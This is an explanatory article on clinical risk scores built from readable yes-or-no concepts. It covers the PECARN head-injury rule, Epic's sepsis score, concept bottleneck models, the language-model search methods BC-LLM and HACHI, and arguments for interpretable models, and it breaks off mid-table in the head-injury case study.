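# Clinical risk models built from readable concepts, and why clinicians may prefer them to opaque risk scores

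## Clinical risk scores, opaque models and concepts

A clinical risk score, or risk model, is a rule or program that uses information about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, or at least to rank patients by risk. The outcome might be death in intensive care, readmission within a month or kidney injury after an operation. Clinicians use these scores to decide who needs a scan, who can go home and whom to see next. Some scores fit on a card and require only a few answers from the examining doctor. Others run inside the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps its notes, test results and prescriptions, and update automatically around the clock.

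Automatic risk models are now common. ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, estimated that 71% of hospitals had predictive models in their record software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The estimate is based on an American Hospital Association survey that about half of hospitals answered. Four in five of the hospitals with such models got at least some of them from their record software vendor. Even so, *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes simple rules as still the most popular in clinical practice. It gives no count, but says clinicians can work out such rules in their heads at the bedside, and experts can audit and change them.

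### A rule for the bedside

When a child has had a blow to the head, a CT scan would show any bleeding, but it also exposes the child to radiation. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* (Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that as many as 1 in 960 head scans in children leads to a solid cancer during the child's lifetime. It also reports that about half of the children assessed for blunt head trauma in US emergency departments get a scan, and that fewer than 10% of those scans show a brain injury.

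The PECARN (Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network) rule identifies children with head injuries who can safely go without a CT scan. To build it, Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues enrolled 42,412 fully or almost fully conscious children at 25 North American emergency departments (*Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, 2009). Only 376 (0.9%) had a clinically important injury, which the researchers defined as one that led to death, neurosurgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube or at least two nights in hospital.

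The rule has one version for children under two and another for older children, each with six yes-or-no questions. For the under-twos they are:

- Is the child's mental state altered?
- Is there a swelling on the scalp anywhere other than the forehead?
- Did the child lose consciousness for five seconds or more?
- Can the doctor feel a skull fracture, or does swelling make it impossible to tell?
- Does the parent think the child is acting abnormally?
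- Was the cause severe, such as a fall of more than three feet?

If all six answers are no, the child is at very low risk and a scan is not routinely necessary. *When is it safe to forego a CT in kids* (2010), a summary for family doctors, opens with a 22-month-old boy who fell about two feet from a chair and has an egg-sized lump on his forehead. He never lost consciousness, has no fracture that anyone can feel and has behaved normally since. The lump does not count because it is on the forehead, and the fall was too short to count. If the doctor also finds him alert, all six answers are no.

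The rule misses very few important injuries. *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (Holmes, Yen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 19,999 new children with minor head trauma at six hospitals. The rule caught all 42 important injuries in children under two and 168 of 170 in older children, and neither of the two children it missed needed neurosurgery. It also raises many false alarms. For the original validation group, the *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* give a specificity (the share of uninjured children whom the rule clears) of 54% for children under two and 58% for older children. Only about 2 in 100 children with at least one yes had an important injury, so failing the rule is weak evidence of one.

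### A score from the record

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, suits automated detection because delay is dangerous and the early signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic records, sells a sepsis score. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. The software scores every patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and sets off an alert when a score exceeds the hospital's chosen threshold. The company says 731 hospitals were using the current version by August 2025.

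Clinicians don't fill in a form to get this score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medications, procedures and previous use of care. A doctor who sees a score of 60 cannot reconstruct it the way the boy's doctor can reconstruct a pass.

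### Complexity and secrecy

A score is opaque when its users cannot follow how the inputs become the output, either because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Epic's two versions show why it is useful to distinguish these causes.

Version 1, from 2018, was a penalized logistic regression with fixed coefficients. Someone could in principle print this weighted sum on a page and work it out by hand, but the model was proprietary. Version 2, from 2022, is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. It adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can obtain full details of how the company developed it. A hospital can therefore read the documentation, but its doctors still can't trace a particular patient's score of 60 through all those trees.

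US regulation has mostly addressed secrecy. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a requirement, in force since January 2025, that certified record software offering a predictive tool give users 31 facts about it, including who built it, who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it performs. These facts describe the tool in general and don't explain why one patient scored higher than another. In October, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the government's final rule eliminates this requirement for "model cards". According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the change takes effect no sooner than 60 days after the rule's publication on October 28, or late December at the earliest.

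### Raw inputs and concepts

A raw input is an uninterpreted entry in the patient's record, such as a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, a heart rate of 112, or the word "diabetes" in a note. A concept is a property of the patient, stated in words a clinician can check, usually as a yes-or-no question.

A lab value or a word in a patient's notes may not show whether the patient has a condition. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. A high value may point to chronic kidney disease, but dehydration or a sudden injury can also raise it within days, and answering "Does the patient have chronic kidney disease?" requires judging kidney function over months. Similarly, the word "diabetes" appears in both "mother had diabetes" and "no diabetes". *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), which uses a large language model to find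 concepts in text, therefore treats "diabetes" as a keyphrase and "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" as a concept, because the question has an answer for every patient.

Someone must also decide how narrowly to define each concept. Smoking could mean that the patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit, and each definition may predict something different. In their 2026 work on kidney injury after surgery, Feng and colleagues worried that two clinicians would answer a loosely worded question differently for the same patient, so they rewrote the questions with examples and limits. For instance, they defined a fast heartbeat as a rate above 100 beats per minute or palpitations. PECARN similarly defines a severe fall as one from above three feet for a child under two and above five feet for an older child.

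### From answers to a risk

A concept-based model is a risk model whose prediction passes through a short list of concepts. Researchers also call it a concept bottleneck model, since nothing else about the patient reaches the final calculation. PECARN comes close to this in spirit, but it combines its answers crudely: a single yes is enough to fail. Most concept-based models give each answer its own weight, usually by logistic regression. With K concepts, the formula is

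risk = sigmoid(b0 + b1c1 + b2c2 + … + bKcK)

Each c is the answer to one question, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each b from b1 onwards is a coefficient, the weight of that concept, and b0 is the sum for a patient whose answers are all no. The sum can be any number, so the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A computer chooses the b's that best fit data from past patients whose outcomes are known.

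Take an invented model of readmission within 30 days that has two concepts. The first is "Does the patient have chronic kidney disease?", with a coefficient of 1.1, and the second is "Does the patient live alone?", with a coefficient of 0.7. The starting value b0 is −2. An invented patient, Mrs. A, has kidney disease and lives alone, so her sum is −2 + 1.1 + 0.7 = −0.2 and her risk is 45%. The model has only four possible outputs:

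| Kidney disease | Lives alone | Sum (log-odds) | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −2.0 | 0.14 | 12% |
| No | Yes | −1.3 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Yes | No | −0.9 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Yes | Yes | −0.2 | 0.82 | 45% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 45% means odds of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The sum in the formula is the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. Each coefficient is therefore the change in log-odds when its answer goes from no to yes and the other answers stay the same. Raising e to the coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which a yes multiplies the odds. The odds ratio is e^1.1, or about 3, for kidney disease and e^0.7, or about 2, for living alone.

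An odds ratio of 3, like the one for kidney disease in the table, means that the odds triple but the risk rises by a smaller factor. Kidney disease raises the risk from 12% to 29% (a factor of 2.4) for a patient who lives with others, and from 21% to 45% (a factor of 2.1) for a patient who lives alone.

Real models of this kind are not much larger. Feng and colleagues' final kidney-injury model has ten concepts. Chronic kidney disease has a coefficient of 1.05, an odds ratio of about 2.9. Minimally invasive surgery has a coefficient of −0.74, an odds ratio of about 0.48, so a yes roughly halves the odds of kidney injury.

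The concepts so far have all been hard, meaning that the model records each one as either yes or no. A soft concept can take any value between 0 and 1. In an example from Feng and colleagues (2024), a person asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a gray breast writes 0, but a program might record 0.2, which passes some information about the blue breast into the final calculation.

### Ranking well and being right about the risk

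Two measures of performance are common in this field, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will go on to have the outcome.

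Suppose a model gives five patients risks of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and the outcome occurs in the first and the third. There are six ways to pair a patient who had the outcome with one who did not. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly, and its only mistake is to put the 80% patient above the 70% one, so it has a respectable AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. But the predictions add up to 3.5 expected cases, and there were two. Dividing every prediction by ten would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict only about a third of a case. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not show that the original risks are too high or that the reduced ones are too low.

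Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis score on 198,494 hospital visits in one health system serving Massachusetts and neighboring areas. The score had an AUC of 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train the model, but they warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The cutoff that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9, and about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis. The same score can also mean different things in different places. Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems they studied, but the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another.

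Readable models can also give inaccurate probabilities. Feng and colleagues fitted their kidney model to 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not, although they report that it follows only 2% to 25% of operations. Sampling equal numbers is a standard way to save effort and does not change the AUC, but the model's probabilities would be far too high until someone lowered b0 to match the true rate. A nurse deciding whom to see first needs only the ranking, but a doctor weighing the risk of a brain injury against the risk of cancer from the scan needs an accurate probability.

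### Three views

One view is that hospitals should build risk scores from concepts, so that a clinician can check each answer and weight. Another is that they should use whichever score performs best in testing, whether or not anyone can read it. A third is that they should keep the opaque score and explain its output afterwards with a second method such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs.

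The disagreement is about how much accuracy a model loses by using concepts, whether the extracted concepts match their names, whether clinicians read the coefficients correctly, which kind of score clinicians prefer, and whether they make better decisions with the kind they prefer.

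## How concept-based risk models are built from patient records

To build a concept-based model, a team chooses the concepts, finds the value of each one for every past patient, and fits the coefficients. A computer can fit the coefficients in moments, but choosing the concepts and extracting their values is slow work that used to require experts. Since 2020, researchers have increasingly automated this work.

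### Concepts that radiologists labeled

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models and described a general way to build them. An encoder, g, turns an input x (say, a knee X-ray) into a value for each concept. A second part, f, predicts the outcome from those values, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Others had built similar models to recognize faces and animals, but neural networks that go straight from image to answer had overtaken them. Koh and colleagues converted such a network into a concept model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match the experts' labels.

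They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits g and f separately. The predictor learns from the experts' labels, although in use it will receive the encoder's guesses.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the encoder's guesses, so the predictor can adjust to concepts that the encoder often gets wrong.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the outcome error plus λ times the sum of the concept errors. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 nothing ties the units to their names, and the result is an ordinary network.

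The medical test used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The concept models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 of a grade with sequential or joint training, 0.435 with independent training, and 0.441 for an ordinary network without concepts. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

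Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, but this was a favorable case because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. In telling 200 bird species apart, the ordinary network got 17.5% of the photographs wrong, compared with about 20% with joint training and 24% with the other two methods. Readmission within 30 days differs even more from the knee example, because no list of findings defines it.

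Koh and colleagues also simulated concept correction, in which a user changes a concept's value and the model recomputes its prediction. They replaced the encoder's estimates with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But no radiologist used the model in this test, and the benefit depended on how the model was trained. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, correction made predictions slightly worse because the units no longer matched their names well. Correction also helped less when the predictor was a plain weighted sum, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is a concern for clinical models because most of them use a weighted sum.

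The method's main drawback, as the team acknowledged, is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data. The team used existing labels from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running research project. Two radiologists had graded severity and joint-space narrowing on each X-ray, with a third settling certain disagreements, and a single radiologist had read the other features. For most features, the radiologists had assessed only people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, so the researchers assumed that everyone else lacked those features. They also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts because almost no X-rays showed them.

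Ten labels for each of 36,369 observations comes to more than 360,000 labels. A hospital that wanted to predict readmission from its notes would have to pay clinicians for similar work and choose the concepts before knowing which ones predict anything. If it later thought of a better concept, someone would have to reread all the notes.

### Concepts from intensive-care measurements

One way to avoid labeling is to let the computer form the concepts itself. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using hourly measurements instead of notes or images. They wanted to predict which intensive-care patients would need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. They used data from 15,552 patients at a Boston hospital, 1,528 of whom needed the drugs.

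The program started with six hours of data on 28 vital signs and laboratory values. It reduced each series to summaries such as its average, its slope and the share of time it spent below a threshold. It then grouped the summaries into four concepts, each a weighted sum, and combined the concepts into a risk with a logistic regression. To keep the groups short, a search added one summary at a time to whichever concept raised the AUC most, and stopped at 40 summaries in all. With only 40 summaries, the model ranked patients about as well as a logistic regression that used the summaries directly.

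But the concepts came without names, so Wu and colleagues reviewed them with one intensive-care specialist. In one version of the model, a group containing urine output, blood pressure and blood urea nitrogen made sense as kidney function. Another version performed about as well but grouped a measure of blood clotting with breathing rate, for no reason obvious to the specialist. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to ease this problem by offering the expert several alternative sets of concepts to choose from. On health-record data, their method found four of five predefined concepts without labels. The expert still has to recognize what each group of measurements represents, and some groups may not represent anything in particular.

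### Searching for questions with a language model

A large language model can start from the words. It can write a question such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" and then answer it from each patient's notes, so every concept has a name from the beginning and nobody has to label anything by hand. BC-LLM (Bayesian concept bottleneck models with LLM priors), which Feng and colleagues posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, builds a search around this ability. The user decides how many concepts the model should have, and the program improves the list one question at a time:

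1. **Key phrases.** The language model reads every note and lists short phrases that describe the patient. A logistic regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns them into a starting list of K questions.
2. **Dropping a concept.** The program removes one question and picks a random half of the patients. On that half, it fits a regression with the K − 1 remaining questions and all the phrases, to see which phrases still add something.
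3. **Proposals.** The language model receives the remaining questions and the most useful phrases, and writes about ten candidates to fill the gap. It also gives each candidate a probability.
4. **Extraction.** The language model answers yes or no to each candidate question for every patient. When a note leaves the answer unclear, it may give a probability instead.
5. **Acceptance or rejection.** The program uses the other half of the patients to decide whether a candidate should replace the question it removed.

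The program then moves on to the next question. In the experiments it went through the whole list about five times. The instructions to the language model rule out some bad questions, such as those that join two unrelated conditions with "or", are almost always answered yes, or nearly duplicate a question already on the list.

The search takes a lot of computation, but less than extracting every concept that might matter. With six concepts, five passes and 800 notes, it needs roughly 24,000 extraction queries, because the language model checks a note for all the candidate concepts at once. Methods that begin with a fixed list often have to extract hundreds or thousands of concepts from each note.

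Splitting the patient data in half is a compromise. A language model given no patient data would suggest many irrelevant questions, and the program would spend time rejecting them. If the model were given all the data, no other patients would be left to test whether a question fit the first ones only by chance.

### The acceptance ratio

Call the half that guided the proposals S and the held-out half H. Let c be the current list of concepts, c′ the list with the candidate in place, X the notes, and y_S and y_H the outcomes in each half. In its basic form, with a single candidate, the program accepts c′ with probability

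α = min{1, p(y_H | y_S, c′, X) / p(y_H | y_S, c, X)}

The numerator is the probability that the model assigns to the held-out patients' actual outcomes when it uses the new list, after learning its coefficients from S. The denominator is the same probability for the current list. The program always accepts the new list if the ratio is above 1, meaning the new list predicts better, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio.

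Small differences in probability compound over many patients. Suppose H has 200 patients and the new list gives each one's actual outcome 1% less probability than the current list does. The ratio is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the program would accept the new list about one time in eight. If the difference were 5% per patient, the chance of acceptance would be about 1 in 29,000.

Accepting a slightly worse question now and then helps the search move past a list that no single replacement can improve. It also lets the program estimate uncertainty. The program keeps the last 20 lists it visits, and if 15 of them include a question about drug use, it estimates a 75% probability that the concept belongs in the model. The final prediction averages the predictions from the saved lists, so it is somewhat harder to interpret than a prediction from one short list, although a team could use just one.

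The formula is a special case of the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution. Write Q(c) for the probability that the language model proposes the concept in c, with the other concepts fixed. The general ratio is

[p(c′ | y, X) Q(c)] / [p(c | y, X) Q(c′)]

By Bayes' rule, p(c | y, X) is proportional to p(y_H | y_S, c, X) × p(c | y_S, X). The second factor is the probability of the concept given only the first half of the data. If the language model proposed each concept with exactly that probability, Q(c) would cancel with p(c | y_S, X) and leave the simpler ratio. With ten candidates, the program first draws one, favoring those that fit the held-out patients, and then applies a longer version of the same test.

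### What the convergence theorem covers

Language models do not propose concepts with exactly the right probabilities, so Feng and colleagues proved a result that does without this condition. It concerns the best list of K concepts, meaning the one that maximizes

L(c) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, c)]

where θ stands for the coefficients, Y for the outcome and E for the average over all patients. As the number of patients grows without limit, the long-run share of time that the search spends on the best list approaches 100%.

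The proof assumes that the patients are independent draws from one population, that one list of concepts beats all others by a clear margin, and that the number of questions the language model might propose doesn't grow too quickly with the data. Most importantly, it assumes that whenever a place on the list is open, the most useful addition is a concept from the best list that is still missing, and that the language model has at least some fixed chance of proposing it. Poor suggestions therefore only slow the search, but a concept that the language model never proposes can't be added.

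The clear margin that the theorem assumes is doubtful in medicine, because "smokes now" and "has ever smoked" may predict an outcome almost equally well. The theorem also describes a search that runs indefinitely, whereas the experiments stopped after about five passes. "Best" here means most predictive given the answers that the language model extracted, so adding more patients won't correct the errors if the model regularly misreads a certain kind of note.

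### A test with five known concepts

Nobody knows the right list of concepts for a real outcome, so Feng and colleagues created an artificial yes-or-no outcome from concepts they chose. They took the sections on the main complaint and social history from real hospital notes in MIMIC-IV, a research database, and generated the outcome from five questions about each patient. Three covered whether the note mentions past or present drinking, smoking or recreational drug use, and two covered whether it implies that the patient is unemployed or retired. Drug use had a coefficient of 5, smoking −4 and the other three 4. The language model had no description of what the outcome represented, so it could not work out the concepts from medical knowledge.

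The researchers trained models with six concepts on 100 to 800 notes and tested them on 500 others. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted about as well as a model given the five true concepts. It also recovered the true concepts better than two simpler methods. In one, the language model proposed its whole list once, and in the other, it added questions after looking at patients the risk model had got wrong. Even with 800 notes, BC-LLM kept several versions of the smoking question, which is reasonable because the data gave little basis for choosing among them.

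This shows that the search can find the right questions when they exist, but a real outcome would probably need more than 400 notes, because weaker effects take more data to detect. A coefficient of 4 means an odds ratio of about 55, while the strongest concept in the team's later kidney model has an odds ratio of about 2.9. When the team applied BC-LLM to real heart failure readmissions, training it on 1,000 patients with an existing risk score as an extra input, the AUC was only 0.64.

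### Adding clinicians to the search

BC-LLM discards questions that predict badly. But a question that predicts well can still be too vague for two doctors to answer the same way, or depend on information that arrives too late to be useful. HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments) adds regular review by clinicians to deal with these problems. Feng and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2026.

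HACHI has an inner loop run by software and an outer loop run by people. The inner loop is a simpler form of BC-LLM. An AI agent, here a language model that can also run statistical tools, extracts key phrases from the notes, proposes questions and uses the notes to answer them. For each candidate question, it fits a logistic regression on one part of the data and measures the AUC on another. The best candidate replaces an existing question only if it gives a higher AUC than that question does.

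This search is greedy, meaning it never accepts a step that looks worse. It runs two to three times as fast as BC-LLM, so clinicians wait less between rounds, but it can get stuck on a mediocre list, and the convergence theorem does not apply to it. It also gives no probabilities for the concepts, so the team runs it several times from different random starting points and compares the lists to get some idea of the uncertainty.

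In the outer loop, clinicians and data scientists meet to review the results. A web page shows them the questions, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients whose outcomes the risk model got wrong, and the risk model's performance on test data. The team can then rewrite the agent's instructions, remove patients from the data, give some patients more weight, or change how the agent selects questions. In a second case study, on head injuries in children, reviewers found that some notes already contained the scan results.

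The teams needed three or four rounds of review, each taking one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours for a process that often takes months. That total covers reviewing and giving feedback, so assembling the records takes additional time.

It is unclear whether the concepts HACHI extracts are hard or soft. The published article describes them as hard, but the January 2026 preprint by Feng and colleagues includes a sample instruction, from the first round of the head-injury study, for the language model to return a probability between 0 and 1. Unless a later step rounds those probabilities, the concepts in that round were soft.

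### Three rounds on kidney injury

Feng and colleagues aimed to predict, from the anesthesiologist's note before an operation, whether a general surgery patient would develop acute kidney injury in the following week. They defined the injury as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the earlier level within seven days. About three quarters of the cases were of the mildest grade.

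The 800 patients with the injury and the 800 without it had their operations at UCSF between January 2016 and March 2024. The study included only patients who had a creatinine test before and after surgery, so it left out people whose doctors saw no reason to test them. The team had one anesthesiologist, one clinical data analyst and two data scientists. They chose ten concepts because the best-known readable score for these patients, the Kheterpal score, uses 11 features.

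The first round used the default instructions and reached an AUC of 0.60. The agent found some familiar risk factors, such as diabetes and poor kidney function, but two of its ten concepts, "renal impairment" and "no kidney disease", were near-opposites. The team considered it a larger problem that the instructions covered only the patient, although the type of operation often matters more for the kidneys.

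For the second round, the team told the agent to consider the surgery as well and to write more specific questions. The anesthesiologist gave examples of possible risk factors, including the length of the operation, the patient's physical fitness and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The new list included exploratory abdominal surgery, minimally invasive surgery and the need for a blood transfusion, and the AUC rose to 0.70.

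The team still found some questions too vague, so in the third round it required the agent to include examples in every question. "Does the note mention the surgery being high-risk?" became a question about major or high-risk surgery, "e.g., major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500mL". The anesthesiologist also suspected that patients' regular medicines might matter, so the team added medicines to the instructions. None of the final ten questions is mainly about a medicine, but the hypertension question gives blood-pressure drugs as an example and the infection question gives antibiotics. The model's AUC was 0.73.

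To check whether the models would hold up over time, the team tested them on patients from April to December 2024:

| Model | Inputs | AUC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACHI round 1: patient only | 10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI round 2: surgery added | 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI round 3: precise definitions | 10 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal score | 11 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
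| One-time list from OpenEvidence | 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The later period is the better test, because the team saw results on the earlier patients after each round and could have unintentionally tailored their changes to those patients. In the later period, nearly all the improvement came from adding surgical factors. The AUC for these later patients fell from 0.77 to 0.76 in the third round, which doesn't support Feng and colleagues' suggestion that precise definitions raised the AUC in that round by making the answers more consistent. Precise questions are still useful if different clinicians will answer them.

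The first round also shows the risk of letting the search run alone, since the resulting model did worse than the existing Kheterpal score. But that score already included the type of surgery, so better initial instructions might have captured much of the gain without a second meeting.

The comparison with OpenEvidence is the fairer of the two. The team used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, to imitate an expert who lists risk factors once and never revises them. They fitted the resulting 30-concept model to the same hospital's patients, whereas Kheterpal's team had developed their score on national data. HACHI's final model beat the 30-concept model by 0.03 in the earlier period and by 0.09 in the later one, with a third as many questions.

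The practical gain is smaller than those figures may suggest. When the researchers set each model to catch about 90% of the injuries in the earlier period, HACHI's model correctly cleared 31% of the patients who stayed well and the OpenEvidence model cleared 27%. The closest available setting of the Kheterpal score flagged every patient. More complex, nonlinear models did no better than HACHI's weighted sum.

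The kidney AUCs are the same in the preprint and the published article. The article adds results at 90% sensitivity, a comparison with nonlinear models, and a check that found the writing style of the instructions had little effect. Some head-injury results changed. At one of the two hospital campuses, for example, the final model's AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and the one-time list's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

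A hospital could use the finished kidney model without a language model by having an anesthesiologist answer the ten questions before the operation. But the coefficients come from the language model's answers to questions that begin "Does the note mention", so a condition missing from the note counted as a no. An anesthesiologist who asks the patient directly may answer yes more often, and the model would then give higher risks than it did in testing. UCSF reports that the researchers plan to test models built with HACHI in real clinical settings.

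## The case for concepts: clinicians can inspect and correct the model

The main argument for building risk scores from concepts is that clinicians can find a model's mistakes and fix them before anyone relies on it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general version of this argument for readable models of all kinds, with examples from criminal justice and power grids as well as medicine.

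### Rudin's argument

Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole or how to treat a patient. A readable model can take a lot of work to build, but she holds that a flawed model does more harm when it deeply affects people's lives. The company that sells a score may have little reason to be careful, since it doesn't suffer when a prediction is wrong. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), and a judge who can't see the calculation has little chance of noticing.

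Her next premise is that an after-the-fact explanation, meaning a second, simpler model that imitates the risk score, can't be fully faithful to the score. If the simpler model matched the score for every patient, a hospital could use it instead. So the simpler model must be wrong for some patients, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If it agrees with the score 90% of the time, one patient in ten gets a wrong explanation.

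An imitation can also give the wrong reasons even when it matches the score's output. Suppose a score uses age and criminal record but not race. Age and criminal record are both correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. A judge would read that race had raised someone's score when it had not. This objection applies most directly to imitations. SHAP divides up the score's actual prediction, so its faults have to be assessed separately.

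Rudin's remaining premise is that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the inputs are already meaningful. She adds that reading a model can help people make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

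She draws a possible rule from these premises for certain high-stakes decisions, which is that nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule so that whoever deploys a black box would have to show that no readable model comes close to its accuracy, a standard that black boxes would rarely meet.

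Many concept-based models only partly meet Rudin's standard. Their final weighted sum is readable, but if a language model answers the questions from the notes, that step is as opaque as the scores she criticizes. This problem does not arise if a doctor answers the questions.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a project from the mid-1990s. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best; on one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

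Another program in the comparison was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that kept the risk low.

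Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their outcomes correctly. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received extra care and appeared to be at low risk.

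The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient to zero or a positive number. In an invented example, a patient without asthma has a sum of −2.2, which gives a predicted risk of 10%. If the asthma coefficient is −0.5, an otherwise identical patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 6%. Changing the coefficient to +0.5 raises that to 15% and doesn't affect predictions for patients without asthma.

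Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. They used a generalized additive model, which works like logistic regression but can give each input a curve instead of a single coefficient, and added terms for ten pairs of inputs. The model isn't strictly concept-based, because many of its 46 inputs are raw measurements such as temperature, but asthma is a yes-or-no input. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and the 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

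The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time the team also found other problems of the kind the earlier researchers had worried about but couldn't see. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd flat stretch, which led the team to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently treated all of them as normal and recorded them as zero.

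Clinicians can easily change the coefficient, but the right new value is hard to determine. Few patients with asthma had gone without intensive care, so the data could not show how many would have died without it. Setting the coefficient to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although Caruana and colleagues say that these patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of the hospital. Any positive value depends on expert judgment, and the test data can't confirm it because the asthma patients in that data also received intensive care. Deleting asthma and retraining could also shift some of its effect to related inputs such as chronic lung disease.

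Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that, as a general rule, a model isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it, even if it was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95. The pneumonia case supports this rule by showing a danger that accuracy tests would miss, but it doesn't show that patients did better with the edited model.

### Leaks in the head-injury model

HACHI's second case study is a more recent example, and its model is fully concept-based. Feng and colleagues wanted to predict which children arriving at an emergency department with a head injury would be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury. They used notes on 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without it, from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of UCSF's children's hospital. The team had one pediatric emergency physician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They limited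 the model to five concepts because PECARN is also short.

Data leakage occurs when the training inputs contain information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. To avoid this, the team used only the history and physical examination from the doctors' notes. For children who had a CT scan, they also left out any triage or nursing notes written after the scan.

| Round | AUC | Problem that reviewers found | Change for the next round |
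|---|---|---|---|
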